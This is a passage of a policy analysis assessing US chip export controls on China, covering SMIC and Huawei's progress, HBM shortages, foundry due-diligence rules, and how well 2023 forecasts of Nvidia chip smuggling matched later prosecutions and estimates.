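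The critics' prediction that controls would speed up China's self-reliance conflicts with this less than it seems to, because a country can work much harder on making its own chips and still end up with fewer and worse ones than it could have bought.

Earlier controls had been weak. The Trump administration put SMIC, China's most advanced foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), on the Entity List in December 2020. But BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Factories can reuse more than 90% of their equipment between some generations, so suppliers could truthfully say their machines had other uses. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. The main exception was EUV machines, which the Dutch government had informally agreed in early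 2020 to keep out of China.

Washington also needed allies to restrict the other equipment, because ASML leads the market for DUV machines too and Japanese companies make many of the remaining tools. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for the more advanced DUV machines that September. Chinese factories had most of a year to stock up before these rules took effect. Even then, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) explain in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, the allies had matched most of the American restrictions on China as a whole, but not the stricter ones on particular factories. A factory that American companies could not supply could still buy certain advanced machines from Dutch or Japanese companies.

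### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV. Chinese state media called the phone proof that the American controls had failed.

The chip was less surprising than the headlines suggested. CSIS notes that SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips, for mining cryptocurrency, by July 2022 at the latest. SMIC had been working on the improved process used in the phone since at least early 2020. The October 2022 rule came too late to stop China from reaching 7 nanometres.

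The phone is much stronger evidence against the hope of pushing China backwards. SMIC got better at making 7-nanometre chips in the year after the rule, using American machines and parts. The policy did set back YMTC, a memory maker that had to drop its plans for a more advanced product, but SMIC mattered more for AI.

In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made with a newer, more advanced SMIC process, N+3, in a Huawei phone. N+3 packs transistors less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, though it is often called a 5-nanometre process too. Patel and colleagues had put it at about 6 nanometres. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a commentary critical of the controls, describes SMIC's 5-nanometre production in 2026 as a pilot.

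These dates allow a rough test of both predictions. TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC made one for the Mate 60 Pro in 2023. TSMC reached 5 nanometres in 2020, and SMIC got close in 2025. China kept advancing, despite the hopes of the controls' supporters, but remained about five years behind. The next step without EUV should be even harder.

### Factories next door

SMIC kept improving partly because it could keep buying equipment. Many of the restrictions depended on what a factory made or whether BIS had listed it, and Patel and colleagues found both conditions easy to get round. In one case, BIS had listed an SMIC factory that made advanced processors, but the SMIC factory next door officially made only older chips and could import nearly any machine. An automated overhead track carried wafers between the two.

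Huawei built its own network on the same principle. Pengjin, which BIS had not listed, was building a factory across the street from a listed maker of advanced processors. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of this equipment came from American companies, some of which legally supplied it from plants in Malaysia and Singapore.

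Patel and colleagues concluded that the government should treat all factories in China as one, because nobody can control where a machine goes once it enters the country. BIS instead extended the list, adding 140 organisations in December 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). It also extended American control to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands. The affiliates rule could have covered some of these sister factories if it had stayed in force.

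### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also used TSMC again to make its AI chips. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, so other companies placed the orders. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip and found a TSMC die inside. The die was traced to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

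Patel and colleagues at first thought TSMC had supplied few dies compared with SMIC, but the estimate later rose sharply. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each was a single processor die, that is enough for a million 910Cs. Huawei was still using up this stock in 2025, when SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that it would run out within nine months.

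The Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of what China could manufacture, because many contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. They show that Huawei could design a competitive AI chip, which few people had doubted, and that TSMC had not found out who its customer was.

### The duty to check who is ordering

Until then, foundries mostly had to watch for warning signs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new red flags and due-diligence requirements BIS gave them in October 2023, but these did not stop the Sophgo orders.

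In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry has to presume that any processor it makes at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip, which needs a licence. The same applies to packaging companies, which join dies and memory into a finished chip. A company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

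- BIS had approved the chip's designer, or the designer counted as "authorised";
- the foundry itself verified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company on a list approved by BIS verified the same thing.

A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count without trusting its customer, by multiplying the die's area by the density of its own process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at roughly 330 square millimetres. Huawei's AI dies are larger than that. If the duty had existed earlier, Sophgo's orders would have needed a licence whatever purpose it gave for them.

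Authorised status was meant as a stopgap for chip designers with no base or parent company in an arms-embargoed country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that these designers had to give the foundry information about their business, which the foundry passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. From 13 April 2026, designers were to keep the status for only 180 days after applying for full approval. Shortly before that date, BIS (2026) postponed this change to 31 December.

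A chip designer could get around the transistor-count limit by splitting a design into smaller chips. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the worry behind the November 2026 amendment, that a Chinese investor could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each design below the limit and order the chips from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea.

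Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer is based in, or has its ultimate parent in, China or another country of concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. For these designers, foundries and packaging companies can rely only on approved or authorised status, and a Chinese company cannot be authorised.

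The rule soon affected TSMC. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites two people who said TSMC had halted the affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rule.

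The amendment also affects companies outside AI. In 2025 many Chinese designers still ordered their phone chips from TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascend processors, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. If those designers now turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines. They will also give SMIC revenue and experience, which the critics of 2022 would cite in support of their view. Front companies in unlisted countries remain a problem when their Chinese owners are well hidden, since the foundry has to find out who the owners are.

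### The control on memory

BIS first restricted HBM in December 2024, more than two years after it restricted processors. It used a measure similar to performance density, which divides a memory stack's bandwidth by its area, and exporters need a licence above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for memory below 3.3 on this scale, if a company from the United States or a close ally ships it directly to a packaging site and meets other conditions.

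Huawei had stockpiled HBM over the two years. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis's figures, reported that the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs and would probably run out by the end of 2025. After that, Huawei would depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, which was only starting to produce HBM. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

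According to Patel and colleagues, the 2022 rule covered CXMT's best memory process. They say that in 2023 BIS changed how it calculated the relevant dimension, which put the process just outside the limit even though CXMT had changed only the process's name. They suspected lobbying by Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that had earned over $3 billion from CXMT, but their evidence was circumstantial.

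American policy on memory also became inconsistent in 2026. That January, BIS agreed to license the H200 for China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that argues for keeping the controls, points out that the H200 contains a type of HBM that no one may ship there separately. The difference has some logic, because memory already attached to an Nvidia processor is hard to reuse in a Huawei one.

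### How many chips Huawei made in 2026

Most of the available figures are plans or forecasts. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries the story and quotes analysts who called the report unconfirmed. The report also gave a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range. IEEE ComSoc notes that this number includes dies Huawei already had in stock and depends on the company's own yield estimates.

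Huawei then moved on to a new chip, the Ascend 950PR. It entered mass production in April 2026 with a target of 750,000 units by the end of the year, according to Jordamøn. This target probably replaces part of the older plan for the 910C, so adding the two together would be a mistake.

Outside forecasts are lower. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That would be enough for 400,000 to 425,000 910Cs, which use two dies each.

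Converting these numbers into H100-equivalents requires a judgement about how the chips compare with an H100. CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well. Comparing peak speeds at 16-bit precision gives a higher figure, 79%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts a Huawei system with 384 of the chips at about 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip.

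When Huawei announced the 950PR in 2025, it promised 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a memory speed of 1,600 gigabytes per second, each about half the H100's figure. The table uses these ratios. Tom's Hardware says the 950PR performs somewhere between an H100 and an H200, but that cannot be true of raw speed, which is the same for both Nvidia chips.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | Kind of figure | H100-equivalents |
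|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's reported plan | 360,000–470,000 |
| Jordamøn | 750,000 950PRs | Huawei's target | About 380,000 |
| 3DTested | 800,000–850,000 dies | JP Morgan's forecast | 240,000–340,000 |
| The Decoder | Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 910Cs | SemiAnalysis's forecast | 150,000–240,000 |

None of these figures counts chips delivered to customers, and there are reasons to expect deliveries to fall short of the target. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has low yields and a production cycle of about eight months, compared with three at TSMC, so a wafer started in May would not become a finished chip until the following January. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its plans for later chips, including the training version of the Ascend 960, but admitted that supply could not keep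 up with demand.

Memory seems to be a tighter limit than processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 75 dies of 700 square millimetres fit on a wafer. Even if only a quarter of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 4.5 million good dies a year, over five times JP Morgan's forecast. SMIC's yields may be worse, and phone chips take up some of its capacity, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Huawei could have used more HBM.

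Epoch AI reached the same conclusion. It counted Chinese HBM, stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled stacks and slower substitutes, and estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. It expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030 as Chinese production grows.

The highest estimate in the table is about half of the 879,000 H100-equivalents that BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026. The dies that Huawei allegedly got from TSMC would amount to at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a year of Chinese production on any of these estimates. A single U.S. government decision or enforcement failure could therefore add more to China's supply than SMIC and CXMT together add in a year.

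### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

China's drive for its own chip industry began before the 2022 rule. The government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, and CSIS says the drive changed from an industrial goal to a top national security priority in 2018, when the United States restricted the telecoms company ZTE. By May 2021, YMTC had spent two years with more than 800 people working full-time to replace American suppliers. Controls earlier and narrower than the 2022 rule had helped to cause all this.

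China's chipmaking effort grew after October 2022. Almost all of Huawei's factory network dates from this period, and Jordamøn notes that the Chinese government launched a third investment fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024. Critics of the controls were right to expect this growth, and few supporters now dispute it.

It is harder to say that China gained from the change. Huawei's history before 2022 is a useful comparison. When the United States first listed the company in 2019, foreign factories could still make chips for it. This gap encouraged Huawei to design replacements for American chips and have them made abroad, so American suppliers lost sales and Huawei lost little. The United States closed the gap in 2020, and the stronger control left Huawei without good replacements for three years. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but it told investors that it hoped to sell 30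 million in 2023.

Without the controls, Huawei would probably have had TSMC make its AI chips, as it did its phone chips. In 2018 only Huawei and Apple sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. China would have had fewer chip factories of its own but far more and better AI chips. Compared with that outcome, the controls made China more self-reliant but left it with less computing power.

The result is worse for Muehlhauser's suggestion that equipment restrictions would help keep the world on a single supply chain. A growing share of China's AI chips now comes from a second supply chain, so tracking or security features that Washington required of Nvidia would not apply to Huawei's Ascend chips.

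That second chain still depends on the first for its machines. After the Mate 60 Pro's launch, industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7-nanometre factory. Huawei has since launched its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. Patel and colleagues complicate the critics' case by pointing out that selling equipment can speed up self-reliance too. Chinese factories install domestic machines next to foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, using the foreign machine as the model to copy.

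Patel and colleagues found from American toolmakers' accounts that the two years after the rule were among the best in the companies' history, although critics had warned that the controls would hurt the industry. Sales were high largely because Chinese customers rushed to buy before the next restriction, so the controls were not denying China much equipment.

### Verdict

The United States adopted equipment controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The United States later added controls on HBM and the duty on foundries. All are still in force, and BIS tightened the duty on foundries in November 2026. Enforcement was poor for most of the period. Unlisted factories bought machines for listed ones, and TSMC unknowingly made a very large number of dies for Huawei. TSMC's halt to Chinese orders suggests that the duty on foundries now has some effect.

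The ban on EUV kept SMIC about five years behind TSMC, and the shortage of HBM kept Huawei's output to a few per cent of Nvidia's, but the controls did not push China back to older technology. Critics correctly predicted that China would try harder to make its own chips. Through 2026 that effort had not made up for what the controls took away, although it could by the end of the decade if CXMT solves the HBM shortage.

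## Forecasts of chip smuggling

The controls left Chinese developers wanting far more computing power than they could legally import or make at home. Two papers published in October 2023 forecast how much of that demand smugglers would meet. Both correctly predicted that smuggling would grow from a very low level, but by 2025 smugglers were probably moving about fifty times as many chips as the central forecast.

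### What the 2023 papers expected

Grunewald and Aird knew of only one earlier estimate of chip smuggling, an unpublished figure of about 50 Nvidia A100s a year. They thought it was too low, because Reuters had since found vendors who could easily get small numbers of A100s in China. Their own guess for 2023 was in the hundreds, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. Buyers had little reason to smuggle while they could legally import the A800 and H800, which were almost as good as the banned chips.

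Grunewald and Aird expected more smuggling later because the fixed performance limit would leave legal chips further and further behind, and because Chinese companies would probably pay more for chips as AI became more useful. In their CNAS working paper, Grunewald and Fist added that the world's stock of controlled chips was growing quickly, which would give smugglers more opportunities.

Grunewald and Aird then described two large smuggling operations that they considered plausible for 2025. In one, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries, each placing small orders with Nvidia's local distributors. They counted 21 distributors, expected the number to grow by 70%, and gave each a 60% chance of being willing to sell to smugglers at any given time. A willing distributor would supply about three shell companies with 100 chips a year each. Multiplying these central values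 gives more than 6,000 chips, but the published median was 1,500, with a range so wide that neither number is very informative.

In the other operation, smugglers set up a few real cloud companies as fronts. The fronts buy servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, rent out some of the chips and send the rest to China. If two fronts each bought 8,000 chips a year, diverted 80% of them and lost 2% on the way, about 12,500 would reach China, close to the published median of 14,000. Suppliers would vet such large customers more strictly than a distributor vets small ones, but an export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the scheme could go unnoticed for years.

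| Forecast for 2025 | Median number of chips | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies | 1,500 | 10–190,000 | 13% |
| A few cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900–210,000 | 33% |
| Overall view | 5,500 | 150–200,000 | About 20% |

The last column uses 25,000 chips because, according to one estimate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly that many A100s. Grunewald and Aird thought 25,000 new chips a year could sustain at least one leading Chinese lab. Their overall estimate was well below the cloud-front estimate, partly because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is "harder in practice than it seems from afar".

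CNAS estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips would likely be smuggled into China each year if people linked to the Chinese state set out to smuggle them on a large scale. It said that ideally no more than tens or hundreds would reach China each year.

### The dispute over whether it was happening

In 2025 Jensen Huang repeatedly denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. According to Quartz, he argued that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. That may be true of the largest systems, but Grunewald and Aird had noted that a server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms. Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted Huang, telling Congress that diversion was happening and calling it "a fact."

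Reporters had already found more than 70 distributors openly advertising Nvidia products in China, according to Semafor's summary of a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The distributors could usually deliver within weeks, and some offered servers for around $300,000. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers had little reason to hide from their customers.

The largest prosecutions came later. In spring 2026, US prosecutors charged six men within three weeks over chips worth billions of dollars, according to CyberScoop.

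### Supermicro

Most of that value comes from one case involving Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and charged him and colleagues with conspiring to break the export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that could not store or use them, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. The only dollar figure the indictment gives for servers that reached China is $510 million, which covers April and May 2025.

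BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the alleged scheme as using forged documents, intermediaries in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. The dummy equipment matters for any policy that relies on inspections, because an inspector who only counts servers could miss the diversion.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced a new version of the indictment, which added Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports an allegation that one of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Liaw is awaiting trial, and no court has tested the allegations.

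### Megaspeed

Journalists and researchers had already been looking into Megaspeed. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, a difference of about 50,000, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation.

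A gap in an inventory is weaker evidence than a shipping record, because some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports a more direct allegation from the December indictment, in which prosecutors say that Shao diverted servers to China while working on Megaspeed's behalf. Prosecutors charged three executives, but not Megaspeed itself.

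C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The company came under closer scrutiny in November 2026, when Huang resigned from Nvidia after revelations about an affair with a woman linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia had reinstated him by 25 November. By then lawmakers and several states were asking whether Nvidia had evaded the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.

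Megaspeed denies the reports about its business, calling their assertions "not supported by verifiable evidence", and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. The company also said Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the reports, had left in August 2025.

### Smaller cases

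Epoch AI lists ten other cases, none involving more than about 10,000 chips. In the smallest, a student carried six. Epoch AI concludes from a plea deal that the 1,776 H100s in one case reached China. Two other entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, probably come from a fraud case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three people over transactions totaling $390 million, the sum of the two entries.

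BISI describes the arrest in March 2026 of three people who had allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certified that the equipment was not going to China. Another indictment, in the Earthmade case, followed in October. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar features across five Justice Department prosecutions, including buyers that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and false labels.

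C4ADS searched public records for smaller flows and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

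The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, a tiny fraction of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The findings are mainly useful for showing who the buyers are and how many small deals leave a public record.

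### From known cases to a total

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and roughly 3% of the world's. It is also more than Huawei was likely to produce in 2026 under any available forecast. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies legally rented abroad.

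A smuggler has to get a chip out of the legitimate supply chain and then deliver it to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated this number separately at each stage.

The diversion method starts from the known cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, and most smuggling probably never comes to light. As median values, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of what the reports describe is accurate and that authorities and journalists have found about 25% of all diversion. A simple calculation with these numbers gives

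282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000.

Epoch AI's median from this method is much lower, about 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI did not assume the two largest allegations were entirely true. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 and Megaspeed for about 111,000. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it used a range that starts at zero, since the missing chips might not have been smuggled.

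Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro total and half of the Megaspeed total reached China. Together with the 30,000 from the other cases, that makes about 191,000, and the calculation becomes

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

The remaining difference arises because the model repeatedly draws random values for every input and takes the median of the results, which need not equal the result of using each input's median. Epoch AI may also have given Megaspeed less weight than the one-half assumed here.

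The detection rate matters more than any of these adjustments. If authorities and journalists had detected only 10% of diversion, the same calculation would give about 1.5 million. At 60% it would give 255,000, and at 80% about 190,000. Epoch AI puts the top of its 90% range for the detection rate at 80% in the main text but at 60% in a note.

No data on chip smuggling support a particular detection rate. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argued that the rate should be higher for chips than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it suggests the rate should depend on the size of the operation. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves many people and records, and is probably much easier to discover than a shell company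 that buys 100 chips. Applying 25% to everything implies that three times as much diversion remains hidden as has come to light, perhaps including other schemes as large as Supermicro's.

The December indictment raises the possibility that the calculation counts some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because the available reporting pointed to different suppliers, but some of the Supermicro servers may have been for Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips are also in the Supermicro total, the simplified estimate falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. However, the indictment also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would justify a smaller discount.

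### The market inside China

The resale method starts from the sellers in China, so it does not require a detection rate. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through the open market.

Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated that about 82% of smuggled chips went through such sellers, which raises the total to about 144,000. The full model's estimate is higher because a few very large sellers can add more chips than many small ones.

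Smuggling during Washington's 2025 ban on the H20 is one reason to allow for very large sellers. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China between April and July of that year. A single seller accounted for almost $400 million.

This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its own weak point is that reporters saw only part of the market. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips but spoke to only 11. Sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same server.

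Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two methods, with more weight on diversion, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so an average of one draw from each often includes a high value, which raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. The errors are probably partly shared, because five cases appear on both lists and both methods depend on the same small group of journalists. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is better supported than the high end, since the alleged cases already come close to it.

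### How the estimates compare

A year earlier, Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) had given a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

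Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table shows the medians and 90% intervals that Epoch AI reports.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

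The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s. ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of older chips. The *Financial Times* report supports Epoch AI's assumption, since it described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after and most widely available model.

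The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria gave Epoch AI feedback. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, the error could have spread to the other two estimates.

The Supermicro allegations are the best independent check on Grunewald and Fist's estimate, which was made nine months before the arrests. Prosecutors worked from company records and messages instead of market reports. One alleged scheme accounts for about 80,000 chips over roughly two years. If even half of these reached China, an annual total above 100,000 across all smugglers is easy to believe.

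### Why the forecasts were too low

The forecasts were of chip numbers, so they are best compared with Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 chips for 2025. This is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's median of 5,500 and above their 95% interval, which ends at 200,000. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 216,000 is also just above the interval. Smuggling probably passed 25,000 chips in 2024, a year earlier than in the scenarios. Grunewald and Aird had given it only a one in five chance of passing that level in 2025.

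One of the forecast's two conditions, a large-scale effort with at least the tacit support of the Chinese state, is hard to check. The public record mostly shows profit-seeking brokers and businesspeople, with little evidence that Beijing directed them. China did let the market operate openly, which might count as tacit support. If it doesn't, the forecast looks even worse, because private traders moved far more chips than the paper expected even from a state-backed effort.

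The other condition, that the United States would add no specific countermeasures, held fairly well. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist still described efforts to counter smuggling as limited. BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms. The profits from three reported cases totaled about $140 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

Timing explains part of the error. Grunewald and Aird published their paper two weeks before BIS banned the A800 and H800. They did not expect large-scale smuggling until Nvidia released a new generation of chips, but the ban removed the legal alternatives at once. They did write that stricter controls or a shortage of legal chips would increase smuggling, so they had the mechanism right even though their estimates did not account for the ban.

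The paper also underestimated the profits. It calculated that smuggling would add only about 3% to the cost of a chip through cloud fronts and about 25% through shell companies. These figures estimated the cost of smuggling, but prices in China depended on what buyers would pay. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the original price, and one order worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. With margins like these, smuggling didn't need a state sponsor. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2024 a marketing executive from New York allegedly drafted a message recruiting partners to move Nvidia chips to China, and called the business "lucrative".

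The forecast was closer as a share of world supply. The top of Grunewald and Aird's range was 4% of the cutting-edge chips Nvidia would make in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock. CNAS had also put its upper bound at hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The full ranges were a better guide to the outcome than the median alone.

The papers were more accurate about where smuggled chips would pass through. Grunewald and Aird named ten countries and territories as the most likely transit points. Their list included Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam and India, which have since appeared in alleged smuggling cases or in C4ADS's trade records.

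Grunewald and Aird also gave a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the volume passing 25,000 chips a year. This was probably right, given Kessler's testimony in 2025. But suspicion did not lead to quick action. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary and the indictment.

### Shell companies or cloud fronts

Smuggling looked like the shell-company scenario when judged by the number of people involved. Dozens of sellers dealt in small lots, used several suppliers and often served universities or start-ups. The transactions that C4ADS identified fit this description well.

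The cloud-front scenario came closer by volume. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 89% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Excluding Megaspeed, Supermicro accounts for 82% of the total. Grunewald and Aird imagined about two fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year, with an upper bound of 60,000. Megaspeed imported about 50,000 a year, and the intermediary in the Supermicro case received about 40,000. The scenario was about right on the number of large buyers. Its estimate of how much each bought was about five times too low, though the actual amounts were within its range.

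If the allegations are true, Megaspeed is the closest match to the paper's hypothetical front company. It is a real cloud company with data centres, and the chips Nvidia could locate would have made it look legitimate. It would have diverted about 37% of its imports, compared with 80% in the paper's scenario.

Grunewald and Aird assumed that a front company would have to deceive its supplier, and they saw the supplier's checks as the main obstacle to buying in bulk. In the Supermicro case, however, prosecutors allege that people inside the supplier took part. The intermediary also seems to have had too little data-centre space to pass as a working cloud company. The paper expected a front company to keep some real chips to show inspectors, but the alleged scheme relied on replicas.

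The 89% figure probably overstates the dominance of bulk buying. A $2.5 billion scheme is more likely to attract prosecutors than a broker with a few dozen chips, so small operations could make up a larger share of undetected smuggling. But at the paper's rate of 100 chips a year each, it would take 1,300 shell companies to match, in a single year, the 130,000 chips in the two big cases. The resale evidence suggests that sellers were often much bigger than these shell companies, but it doesn't show where they got their chips. For now, the cloud-front scenario, with corrupt insiders added, better describes where most of the smuggled chips came from.

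### Verdict

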